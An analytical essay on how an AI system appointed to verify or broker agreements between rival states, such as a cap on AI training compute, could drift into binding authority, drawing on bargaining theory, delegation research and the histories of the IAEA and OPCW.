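# How AI Systems Trusted to Verify and Broker Agreements Between Rival States Could Become Binding Global Authorities

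## What would an AI verifier or broker between rival states do?

An AI verifier between states would be an AI system that two or more governments appoint to check whether each of them keeps an agreement, and to report what it finds. An AI broker would have the wider job of helping rivals reach or keep agreements, by verifying, mediating or advising, and would work only while they consented. No pair of rival powers is known to have appointed either. The idea attracts interest because governments negotiating arms control have long wanted proof of each other's compliance but have seldom wanted foreign inspectors inside their most secret buildings. The worry is that a broker could gain far more power than its founders planned, as some international bodies have. It would become a ruler if its decisions bound the parties even when they objected, and they could not in practice dismiss it.

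### Why rivals miss deals that would help both

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the standard account of why rivals need outside help. War destroys things, so two states that could foresee its result should both prefer to divide the prize peacefully. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1 to each of them. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A can then expect 0.5 from war and B can expect 0.3, so any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both. The width of that range, 0.2, is the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting. Such a deal exists as long as war is destructive, the prize can be divided and neither side likes taking risks.

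Fearon's explanation of why leaders miss a bargain that both sides would prefer to war rests largely on two obstacles. The first is that each state has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a motive to misreport it. If B wrongly puts A's chance of winning at 0.3, B expects 0.6 from war and will concede no more than 0.4, which is less than A can get by fighting. A can protest that it is stronger than B thinks, but B knows that a weak A would say the same.

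The other obstacle, the commitment problem, remains even when both sides know everything. A party cannot make a believable promise if it could gain later by breaking it. In a simplified two-period version of Fearon's argument, the prize is worth 1 in each period, and a war today decides who gets it in both. A has a 0.3 chance of winning a war today but will have a 0.8 chance tomorrow. If B attacks today, it expects 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3, where 0.1 is its loss from fighting. If B waits, it can get at most the whole prize, 1, today, and tomorrow A need leave it only 0.1, which is what B could then expect from a war (0.2 − 0.1). Waiting therefore brings B at most 1.1, so B attacks. Both would do better if A could bind itself today to leave B, say, 0.4 tomorrow, but nobody is there to enforce that promise.

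AI development has some of the same structure. Suppose A and B agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations, the arithmetic steps that chips carry out during training. Reaching that cap would take 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, about 116 days. The two states appoint an AI to check each other's data centres. Without it, B cannot see how much computing A has used to train a model, and A has a strong incentive to understate the figure. If a secret run could give A a lasting lead, B cannot rely much on A's promise to stay under the cap, even if A's present leaders sincerely mean it.

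Verification directly addresses the problem of private information. It helps with the commitment problem only if it detects cheating early enough, and the penalty is heavy enough, to remove the gain from cheating. Suppose A would gain three times as much from an undetected breach as it would lose if B caught it. A then gains on average from cheating unless the chance of detection is above three in four. If B could triple the penalty, a chance just above one in two would be enough. The less reliable the inspection, the harsher the penalties must be to deter cheating, which is one reason why a body that starts by monitoring may attract proposals that it should also punish violations.

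### Verifying, mediating, arbitrating, enforcing

Diplomats keep these jobs apart, and the difference between them is mostly a difference in who decides.

Verification means gathering and assessing evidence about whether a party is keeping an agreement. The parties decide what to do about the result. Mediation means helping them negotiate by carrying messages and suggesting terms, which either side can refuse. Arbitration means that a third party rules on a dispute and the parties have agreed beforehand to accept the ruling. Enforcement means penalizing a breach or making it impossible, through sanctions, force or physical control over something the offender needs.

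Argentina and Chile went through most of this list in their dispute over a few islands in the Beagle Channel. In 1977 an arbitral award gave the islands to Chile. Argentina declared the award void, nobody enforced it, and by the end of 1978 the two countries were close to war. Vatican mediation then led to a treaty in 1984. The mediator got the settlement despite having less legal power than the arbitrators, so formal authority is a poor guide to influence.

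States also check each other's compliance with their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's use of these. Satellites could count missile silos, but they are much less useful for verifying a cap on training. From orbit, B might see A's data centre, cooling plant and power lines without knowing whether the chips are training a large model or serving customers. Finding out would require a person or an automated system to check inside the data centre.

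### What an AI could add

The most obvious benefit of an AI verifier is that it could read more records than human inspectors can. A large data centre produces too many records of chip use, power draw and network traffic for any team of people to read, and a breach may show only when the records are combined. If A splits a run between two sites, with 6 × 10^25 operations at each, each site looks compliant on its own, but the whole run exceeds the cap by a fifth. An AI that reads both sites' records could catch this.

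An AI that reads everything would also raise many false alarms. If B's data centres run 100,000 innocent computing jobs a month and the AI wrongly flags one in a thousand, A receives a hundred false accusations every month. Someone has to sort the false alarms from the real ones, and the cheapest option is to use the AI itself, which would then decide which suspicions reach a government.

An AI might also read secrets without passing them on. Human inspectors remember what they see, and their employers can question them when they get home. A and B could in principle run the AI on sealed hardware, let it examine A's training code, allow it to output only "compliant" or "not compliant", and then erase it. Whether engineers can build a system that both states would trust is a hard technical question, and much depends on who made the model and the chips it runs on.

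The same ability could help in mediation. In the first bargaining example, A would accept anything above 0.5 and B would concede anything below 0.7, so a broker that knew both figures could tell the two sides that a deal was possible without revealing either number. But even if the broker keeps its figure confidential, A still gains by claiming that it needs 0.65. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general form of this difficulty in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). They showed that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no voluntary scheme without outside money can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. This limit applies to an AI that only asks questions, but one that inspects the chips and logs itself can partly avoid it, because it need not take A's word.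 Such inspection works far better for computing records than for a leader's willingness to fight.

The remaining attraction is that the rules would be fixed. A and B could test one frozen version of the system on invented cases before they sign, and know that it will treat identical evidence from both countries identically. Human inspectorates have trouble promising that. But fixed rules can still be vague if they rely on terms like "training run", which is not very definite.

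### How things stand in December 2026

No AI system is known to hold binding authority between states. So far there is one announced plan, some demand, and a new diplomatic process between the United States and China.

Donald Trump proposed the plan in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The convention has banned these weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate, and the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001. Trump's speech contained no design, budget or timetable, and no working system is publicly known to have followed. Biology would also be a hard place to start, because the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons. A verifier would often have to judge a laboratory's intent, whereas a verifier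 of the training cap could rely mostly on counting.

In July 2026, staff at AI companies also called for tools to pace AI development. Such tools would need some form of verification to work between rival states, since neither government is likely to slow down just because the other promises to.

Talks between Washington and Beijing have moved faster than either of these, but towards a more modest goal. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI risk, and at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 the two countries agreed on a new round of safety talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports the views of former US officials who saw the talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Such insight is private information in Fearon's sense, which suggests that each side values the dialogue partly for what the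 other inadvertently reveals.

At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, and promised a next meeting "by November". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in *Urgent* (2026), announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence with the next round "in November". The differences are trivial, but they arose in a few lines that both governments had just agreed on. More seriously, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*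 (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, described the summit as having no major breakthroughs, though some analysts thought its working-level mechanisms were important.

Asked whether bilateral dialogue with the United States would be enough, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

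The most detailed public agenda comes from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a Chinese commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposed that the November round define and grade serious risks, and that it settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if it fails to. This is only commentary. But unlike a simple hotline, any agreement like it would require somebody to decide whether a given event was a "serious loss of control" and whether a report had come too late.

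The dialogue has met once, at least in an early form, before the summit that formally created it. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still saying that it would involve sharing methods for testing models and setting up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had meanwhile said that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the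 talks should take up next, still listed the round as due that month.

The two presidents discussed AI in person in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says only that Xi called more broadly for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control, and does not mention the dialogue.

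An AI verifier is therefore still some way off. The summit announcements provide for talks between officials, and both governments say that humans must stay in charge. That principle would probably stop A and B from openly appointing an AI to rule on their disputes. It would do much less to prevent an arrangement in which a human official signs every finding the AI makes because the official has no independent way to check it.

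### Mission creep and its three routes

A third party's mandate is the tasks and powers the parties have given it. Mission creep is the growth of those tasks or powers beyond the original mandate. It can result from the third party's own acts, the parties' later choices, or the parties' dependence on the third party. The training cap shows how each would work.

An AI broker's authority can grow through its own rulings on ordinary questions, even if the AI has no ambition to expand it. For example, A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, stops for six weeks, then trains the same model further with another 5 × 10^25. A has broken the cap if this counts as one run, but not if it counts as two. The agreement does not settle which it is, yet the AI must still return "compliant" or "not compliant". Either answer fills a gap in the treaty, and if the AI treats the next such case the same way,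 companies in both countries will start planning around a rule that neither government wrote.

A and B can expand the AI's role openly through later agreements. After two quiet years, they might ask it to count chips as well, since it already has access to the buildings. After a quarrel over a late response, they might agree that a finding of "not compliant" automatically halts chip shipments to the offender. The AI would still read records and return a verdict, but the verdict would now trigger a penalty. Such changes may be sensible, since governments are entitled to delegate and the cap may need a stronger penalty to survive. The danger is that small, reasonable steps could add up to an authority that neither government would have accepted at the start.

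B can come to depend on the AI without any change to the mandate it signed. Because the AI works well, B lets its own analysts move to other jobs and stops paying for the satellites and sources that once watched A's data centres. Then the AI reports a breach that B believes never happened. B needs its own evidence to contest the finding, but it no longer collects any. It still has the legal right to withdraw, but if it did, A would go unwatched for however many years B needed to rebuild its monitoring.

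## When does a broker become a ruler?

A treaty could call the AI a technical adviser and still give it more power than most courts have. The AI's power depends on which decisions A and B have handed over to it, and on what each state can do when it disagrees with the result.

### A ladder of delegated powers

*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) defines delegating authority as two or more states empowering an international body to make decisions or take actions. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include bodies whose decisions are not binding and private bodies, such as the International Accounting Standards Board, whose standards the European Union has told its members to follow. A company that ran the AI for A and B could therefore hold delegated authority.

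Bradley and Kelley list eight types of authority without ranking them, but one can rank them roughly by how much A and B would still decide for themselves.

The lowest level is research and advice. A and B might ask the AI to study how a company could hide a training run and to recommend which records inspectors should collect. The AI decides what to recommend, but nothing happens unless the governments act. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes keeping the planned American system at about this level. The system would read states' voluntary annual reports and public data, and pass leads to human analysts. Even at this level, the choice of training data matters. Of the 113 states that filed reports, 74 kept them restricted, so a system trained on the public ones would scrutinize the most open states most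 closely.

Some monitors only collect information and pass it on, while others also declare whether a state is complying. If the AI tells B how many operations each of A's runs used, B decides whether A broke the cap. But the AI makes that decision itself if it may output only "compliant" or "not compliant", so restricting its output to protect A's secrets also gives it more authority.

Agenda-setting means formal control over what a decision-making body considers. If A and B set up a joint commission that may discuss only the suspected breaches the AI refers to it, the AI decides which complaints the commission never hears. Policy implementation means carrying out what the parties have already agreed. If the AI spends a shared inspection budget, for example, it decides which data centres get frequent visits.

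With adjudication, the AI decides a particular dispute. If A says that two training sessions on the same model were separate runs and B says they were one, the AI rules for one of them. The ruling may be advisory or binding. In *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, Koremenos (2008) found that almost half of international agreements delegate something, and that states delegate adjudication more readily than any other task. She also found that states turn to outside bodies more often when they face uncertainty and enforcement problems. A cap on training involves a lot of both, so A and B would probably be somewhat inclined to delegate adjudication to the AI.

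Regulation reaches further than adjudication because it covers future cases. For example, the AI might announce that any two sessions on the same model within 90 days count as one run. Bradley and Kelley group enforcement with monitoring because both are meant to induce compliance. Unlike monitoring, though, the power to shut down A's chips lets the AI decide when A gets hurt.

Legislation is the power to change the treaty or issue binding directives. As training methods improve, a run of 10^26 operations will produce a more capable model than it did when A and B signed. If the AI may respond by lowering the cap to 5 × 10^25 without either government's ratification, it decides what A and B have promised each other. States seldom grant this power, although at the International Monetary Fund, 85 percent of the votes can put some amendments into effect over objections.

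The last type, redelegation, can be combined with any of the others. It would let the AI pass its work to a contractor or a newer model, and so choose who makes the decisions.

A body's place on the ladder is an imperfect guide to its power. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, issues binding judgments but cannot enforce them. The Security Council can enforce them, but it had never done so when Bradley and Kelley were writing. They also point out that a vague mandate gives a body more freedom than a precise one, which matters a great deal for an AI that has to apply a term like "training run".

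### Who decides what the treaty leaves out

No treaty can list every case that will come up. Economists ran into the same difficulty when they asked why one firm would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish two kinds of rights. Specific rights are those the contract assigns, and residual rights of control cover everything else. Hart (2017) reduced the issue to a question in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*: "who has the right to decide about the missing things?" In Grossman and Hart's example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't cover another run, so whoever owns the printing press decides.

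The training cap does not specify, for example, whether a run that stops for six weeks and then resumes counts as one run or two. Suppose that resuming is worth 10 to A and costs B 4. If the AI counts two runs, A goes ahead, gaining 10 while B loses 4. If the AI counts one run, A needs B's permission, and any payment to B between 4 and 10 would leave both better off than if A stopped. If they settle on 7, each gains 3. A trains the model either way, but the AI's choice to count one run rather than two moves 7 from A to B. Similarly, in Grossman and Hart's model, the firms can always bargain their way to an efficient decision afterwards, but whoever holds the residual right gets a better deal.

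Unlike the printer, who profits from owning the press, the AI need not gain anything from its rulings, which might make it a fairer judge than either state. But the residual right to decide unclear cases is still valuable to anyone who can influence how the AI reads them, such as the company that trained it.

A and B could try to keep the residual right for themselves by letting the AI answer "the treaty does not say" and sending those cases to their commission. This would help, but the commission may deadlock, and the outcome then depends on the default. A in effect holds the residual right if it may continue training until the commission agrees otherwise, and B holds it if A must stop in the meantime. The AI would also still decide which cases were unclear enough to send.

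### Four questions to ask

The AI is still acting as a broker if a single state can reject its finding, give its reasons and keep the agreement in force. A and B could almost certainly set aside a finding they both disliked, but a finding against A will usually please B, so A has to be able to refuse alone. A also needs to be able to refuse in practice, because a legal right to refuse is not worth much if A would lose its chip supply by using it.

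The AI's power stays close to what the governments signed if they decide what the text leaves open. If the AI decides instead, its power grows with every case they failed to foresee, and there will be many in a field that changes as quickly as AI. How a broker might use that freedom is a separate question, but A and B can at least find out in advance who has it.

Suppose the treaty lets the AI inspect "relevant records", and the AI demands the accounts of A's electricity companies because it suspects an undeclared data centre. If the AI has the final say on what is relevant, it sets the limits of its own mandate. In 1994 the committee that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights claimed a similar power, the authority to judge whether states' reservations to that treaty were valid. Several states, including the United States, disputed the claim. A and B could also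 dispute their AI's demands, provided that they had kept control of access to their sites and data.

Whether a broker has become a ruler depends partly on whether the parties can dismiss it. Bradley and Kelley note that the United States withdrew fairly easily from a protocol on settling consular disputes in 2005, because the protocol stood alone. Leaving the euro would be much harder, because membership is tied to so much else. Dependence can also trap a party. Hart describes a power plant built next to a coal mine, for which coal from anywhere else may be too expensive to transport. A state that had given up its own monitoring would depend on the broker in a similar way.

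A broker becomes a ruler when its decisions are binding and states cannot leave the arrangement. Either condition alone is familiar and often harmless. For example, an arbitration panel can bind two states in a single case and then dissolve, while an adviser can keep its post for decades even though governments ignore much of its advice. The questions about gaps and limits show how far a broker's binding power could spread once a state cannot leave.

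But designing the AI so that every answer favoured the parties' freedom would be a mistake. If A could reject any finding and dismiss the AI on the day A was caught breaking the agreement, the AI would add little to A's promise, and the commitment problem would remain. A and B have good reason to make it hard for either of them to leave alone in the middle of a dispute, but much less reason to give up the ability to end the arrangement together. Even joint dismissal gives A limited protection, though, because B will want to keep an AI that has just ruled in its favour.

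### Does a mediator need the power to enforce?

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) proves that, in its model, a mediator who can only make suggestions prevents exactly as many wars as an arbitrator who can impose a settlement. The model therefore contradicts one argument for giving the AI more power, which is that rivals would ignore a mediator that could not enforce its proposals.

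In the model, two states dispute a prize worth 1, and war shrinks it to θ. Each state is strong with probability q and weak otherwise, and knows its own strength but not its rival's. Equally matched states each expect half of what survives a war, while a strong state fighting a weak one expects a larger share, p. If θ = 0.8, p = 0.75 and q = 0.4, a strong state expects 0.6 from fighting a weak rival and 0.4 from fighting a strong one. Not knowing which it faces, it expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 from war, so it will refuse an even split.

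The arbitrator hears a private report from each state and can then impose a division. Weak states want to claim to be strong, so the arbitrator deters them by sometimes walking away when both states claim strength, which leads to war. With these numbers, the best arbitrator gives a strong state 0.575 of the prize when it faces a weak one, splits the prize evenly between equals, and walks away from 62.5 percent of the cases in which both are strong. The chance of war is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.625, or 10 percent.

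A mediator hears the same reports but cannot impose 0.575, because a strong state that knew its rival was weak would rather fight for 0.6. The mediator therefore keeps the strong state unsure of its rival's strength. When a strong state faces a weak one, the mediator proposes 0.6 for the strong side three times in four and an even split the fourth time, which averages 0.575. A strong state that receives the even split cannot tell whether its rival is weak (a probability of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15) or whether its rival is strong and there was no walkout (0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15). The two cases are equally likely, so it would expect 0.5 from war, the average of 0.6 and 0.4. It would gain nothing by fighting, and in the model it accepts. The chance of war is again 10 percent.

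The result holds throughout the model, but the mediator needs this trick only when the chance that a state is strong falls in a middle range. Hörner and colleagues define that range with two ratios:

- λ = q / (1 − q), the odds that a state is strong.
- γ = (pθ − 1/2) / (1/2 − θ/2), a strong state's gain from fighting a weak rival instead of splitting evenly, divided by its loss from fighting a strong one.

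If λ is at least γ, strong rivals are common enough that everyone accepts an even split. If λ is at most half of γ, both states would have accepted the arbitrator's best rulings voluntarily. Concealment has to replace force only when λ is between those values. In the example, γ is 1, so this middle range is where the chance that a state is strong is between one in three and one in two.

Much of the broker's effect comes from confidentiality. If the two states announced their strength to each other, the best truthful outcome in this example would leave a 13.3 percent chance of war, compared with at least 40 percent if they exchanged no information.

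This implies that A and B can reach a deal without letting an AI impose one. But the conclusion depends on several assumptions, and some of them fit an AI verifier badly.

The mediator must be able to commit to sometimes ending talks without proposing a settlement. If both states truthfully report that they are strong, both would accept an even split, and any humane mediator would be tempted to propose it. But if weak states expected that, they would falsely claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator who cannot make this commitment does no better than direct talks. A frozen AI system might make the commitment more believable than a human diplomat could. However, A and B would have to accept a machine that deliberately lets some avoidable wars happen. They would also have trouble checking it, because they could not tell from any single proposal whether it had followed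 the agreed odds.

The model's mediator is also unbiased, with no money to offer and no information of its own. An AI that inspects data centres has a great deal of its own information, so the model does not cover it. The kind of uncertainty matters too. Hörner and colleagues note that earlier work by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found no advantage in private shuttle diplomacy when the states were unsure about each other's costs of war rather than their chances of winning.

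The model's most important limit is that it ends when the states accept a division, so neither can break the deal later. A training cap, however, has to last for years, and A could sign, wait and then start a secret run. The case for enforcement therefore has to rest on the danger of later cheating. Even then, the AI need not be the enforcer. It could report the breach, and B could respond by exceeding the cap too or cutting off trade.

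### Advice that everyone follows

The Roman Senate is a good test of whether an adviser can rule. As the historian Bret Devereaux explains in *Collections* (2023), the Senate of the middle Republic could only issue opinions, which bound nobody, yet Romans almost always followed them. It could not pass laws, judge court cases, appoint magistrates or command armies, but it largely ran foreign policy and finance. A magistrate who defied it became an ordinary senator again after his one-year term, and then needed other senators' help to win higher office. Voters also took the Senate's opinions seriously.

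The Senate came close to ruling individual magistrates, because refusing its advice was legal but could ruin them. It had less power over the citizens as a whole, since a law passed by a popular assembly always overrode a Senate opinion, and the assemblies did not always defer. An AI adviser could be in a similar position. If A's parliament, allies and trading partners all trust the AI, a minister who rejects its finding will suffer for it, even if the treaty allows the rejection.

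There is also a quieter way for advice to become decisive. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a boss can always overrule a subordinate. But a boss who knows too little will approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. Let E be the probability that the boss is informed, e the probability that the subordinate is, B the value of the boss's preferred choice, and α the fraction of that value which the boss can expect from the subordinate's preferred choice. Before subtracting the cost of becoming informed, the boss expects:

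E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Becoming informed is therefore worth B × (1 − eα) to the boss. That is half of B if eα is 0.5, but only a twentieth if the subordinate becomes so reliable that eα reaches 0.95, and a busy boss will then sensibly stop checking. Aghion and Tirole add that overload, urgency and having several bosses all increase a subordinate's real authority. An AI verifier that sent thousands of findings to two governments, some needing an answer within hours, would meet all three conditions, and its reliability would increase its real authority further.

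It is hard to tell influence from authority by counting how often governments agree with the AI. The AI has influence when it changes what a government believes or wants, and authority when the government complies even though it disagrees. If a government's analysts check every finding and always concur, the AI has enormous influence over that government but no authority. If the analysts stopped checking years ago, the record of agreement looks the same, but the government has lost the means to disagree. The government could find out which situation it is in by occasionally adding a false finding to the real ones and seeing whether its officials catch it.

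### Findings that trigger penalties

Suppose now that the treaty halts chip shipments to any state the AI finds "not compliant". If the finding rests on a fact B could check again, such as the number of chips in a building, the AI is arguably still only a verifier, since it reports the fact and A and B chose the penalty themselves. That argument is much weaker when the finding depends on whether two sessions were one run. The AI is then acting as a judge, because nobody makes a further judgment before the penalty takes effect.

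Governments can also attach consequences to a body's findings long after it began work. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body founded in the 1960s, publishes food standards that are not binding in themselves. Bradley and Kelley explain that a later World Trade Organization agreement made them presumptive rules, so a government that wants stricter ones must produce scientific evidence of a risk. The European Union lost a dispute over hormones in beef on this point. Other governments could likewise write the AI's verdicts into their own export rules without asking A or B.

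Automatic penalties also make errors more harmful. Even if a second check caught 99 of the 100 false alarms that B's data centres might set off in a month, one would remain. If the system only gave advice, that false alarm would lead to an awkward meeting, but with automatic penalties, a false alarm would stop B's chip shipments every month.

Much therefore depends on who has to act after the AI reports. If the penalty takes effect unless both governments cancel it, A can keep a mistaken penalty on B by doing nothing. If it takes effect only when A confirms it, the AI supplies evidence and A's government is responsible for the decision. This protects B only if A's officials check the evidence before they confirm.

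## How have international secretariats and inspectorates outgrown their first mandates?

Member states usually give a new international organization a short list of tasks. Years later its permanent staff, the secretariat, often do much more. A and B would want to know who caused that growth. If governments chose each step, A and B can refuse the steps they dislike, but if the staff drove it, they might notice a new power only after their AI had begun to use it.

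### Slack and expertise

Principal-agent theory, which economists first developed for firms, treats the member states as principals who hire the secretariat as their agent. The agent has its own interests, such as a larger budget or a longer career. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) applied the theory to bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the European Commission. The central idea is agency slack, meaning action by the agent that its principals do not want.

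Slack depends on disagreement among the principals. Suppose the training cap does not say how many data centres the AI may inspect each month. A wants 2, B wants 8, and both must sign any change to the AI's practice. If the AI settles on 7, A would prefer fewer, but B will not sign anything lower, so 7 stands. Any number from 2 to 8 would stand for the same reason. If A wanted 4 and B wanted 5, the AI could choose only 4 or 5, because both states would sign an order reversing any other number. The theory predicts staff-driven growth where states disagree, and little of it where they agree and watch closely.

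Barnett and Finnemore's *Rules for the World* (2004) explains the growth of secretariats by their authority rather than by self-interest. It argues that governments defer to a secretariat because it appears to know its subject and classifies the cases that come before it. The UN's refugee agency, for instance, helps decide who counts as a refugee, and a government that accepts the label has largely accepted how the person should be treated. A secretariat can grow this way without quarrels among member states or ambition among its staff. The growth should appear as new definitions and expert judgments, which governments mostly accept because they seem to be part of the secretariat's job.

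### From declared material to undeclared activity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to build them. Most of these states have signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, based on a model text that member states negotiated in 1970 and 1971. For the next twenty years, inspectors mostly compared the material a state had declared with what they found at its declared facilities. They did not search the rest of the country for undeclared material.

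That practice failed in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme, part of it at Tuwaitha, a site the agency had visited regularly. In September 1991, the IAEA's Board of Governors and its General Conference, in which all members sit, responded by asking the director-general, Hans Blix, to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete as well as correct. In February 1992, the Board reaffirmed that the agency was entitled to make sure all of a state's peaceful nuclear material was under safeguards. It did so through a summary by its chairman, without a formal resolution.

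North Korea was the first hard test of the agency's authority. Samples from North Korea suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection, which goes beyond the routine schedule, at two sites that North Korea had not declared as nuclear. North Korea refused. The United States showed the Board satellite photographs of the sites, and the Board declared the access "essential and urgent". In March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors never got the access Blix had requested. The agency had gained considerable formal authority, but it still could not force a determined state to admit its inspectors.

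At the end of 1993, the Board asked the secretariat to propose stronger safeguards. The secretariat sent the Board its proposals in 1995, divided into two groups. The first contained measures that the staff thought existing agreements already allowed, including a plan to assess each state's nuclear programme as a whole instead of one facility at a time. The second contained measures that needed fresh consent. These became the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. It gives inspectors wider access to information and places, but only in states that accept it, and some, including Brazil, have declined. The division between the two groups mattered because states that could refuse the protocol could not easily refuse a new reading of an agreement they had already signed, and the secretariat made the first proposal about which measures belonged in each group.

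Staff took more of the lead in the next round. In 2002, the secretariat presented a framework for tailoring inspections to each state, and the Board "took note" of it, a phrase that signals neither approval nor disapproval. The secretariat went ahead with the approach, which it called the "state-level concept" by 2005, and in 2010 it planned to extend it to every state. The names changed so often that some governments could not tell whether "information-driven safeguards", "integrated safeguards" and the state-level concept were the same thing, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014).

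Russia challenged the concept in 2012, although it has no comprehensive safeguards agreement. It and several other states feared that the agency would make subjective political judgments about countries, and they questioned whether the secretariat could act without the Board's approval. The director-general answered with an 11-page report in 2013, and the Board again only took note. A longer explanation, the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2014), described the concept as working within the existing legal framework. The critics slowed the secretariat and made it explain itself, but did not stop it. Hibbs (2020) still described Washington and Moscow as drifting apart over nuclear verification.

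Whether the IAEA outgrew its mandate depends on what counts as the mandate. Rockwood argues in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the agency had the power to look for undeclared material from the start, because the drafters of the 1971 text rejected a proposal to confine inspectors to what a state reported. Rockwood was a lawyer for the agency from 1985 to 2013 and is defending its position, but the drafting history is good evidence. Even so, the agency's practice was much narrower for twenty years, and states planned around it.

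States plainly chose the growth of 1991 to 1997, after a shock that frightened most of them. The staff had more to do with the state-level concept, though resolutions since 2006 had encouraged them. Barnett and Finnemore's account fits the concept's first decade well, because governments let the experts redefine what was to be inspected, with little objection. Principal-agent theory better explains the period after 2012, when the members were too divided to endorse the concept or withdraw it.

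### Naming the perpetrators in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has overseen the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Its inspectors check states' declarations and observe the destruction of declared weapons. In 2018 it gained the power to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Its staff had taken the first step towards that power in 2014.

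On 29 April 2014, after repeated reports of chlorine attacks in Syria, Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü announced a fact-finding mission. No article of the convention provided for a mission in this form. The mission's first report, OPCW (2014), cited as its basis his "general authority" to uphold the convention's purpose, along with decisions of the Security Council and the OPCW's Executive Council. Syria's government also consented in an exchange of letters. The mission could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them.

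In 2015, the UN Security Council gave the job of naming perpetrators to a separate body run jointly by the UN and the OPCW. It blamed the Syrian government for four chemical attacks and the Islamic State for two (Meier 2018, *Chemical Weapons Attacks*). Russia, Syria's ally, called the findings biased and vetoed an extension in November 2017, so the body closed.

Western governments then looked for a place where Russia had no veto. On 18 May 2018, a French-led coalition called for a special session of the OPCW's members. Britain and ten other states formally requested it on 29 May, and more than 64 states backed the request. Üzümcü helped by speaking in favour of an attribution role at an event in London in May and describing its absence as a "major gap" in Washington in June, according to Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*.

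Britain circulated a draft on 13 June and a revised one on 22 June. On 27 June, after defeating five amendments, the members adopted it by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. Russia, China, India, Iran and South Africa were among those voting against. The convention requires two-thirds of the states present and voting, and abstentions do not count as votes, so the draft needed 71 of the 106 votes cast. If abstentions had counted, it would have needed 88 of 132 and failed.

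OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) required the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. It also let the director-general help any other state that asked for experts to investigate an attack on its territory. Russia replied in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018) that only an amendment to the convention could create such a power. Russia had a practical reason to insist on an amendment, since a single negative vote can block one.

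The opponents next tried to block the funding. In October 2018, the 41-member Executive Council voted 27 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a budget that covered the new work, one vote short of the required two-thirds of its whole membership. In November, the full conference passed the budget by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions (McLeish, *Chemical weapons*). The investigators started in June 2019 and published their first report in April 2020, which blamed Syria's air force for three attacks in March 2017.

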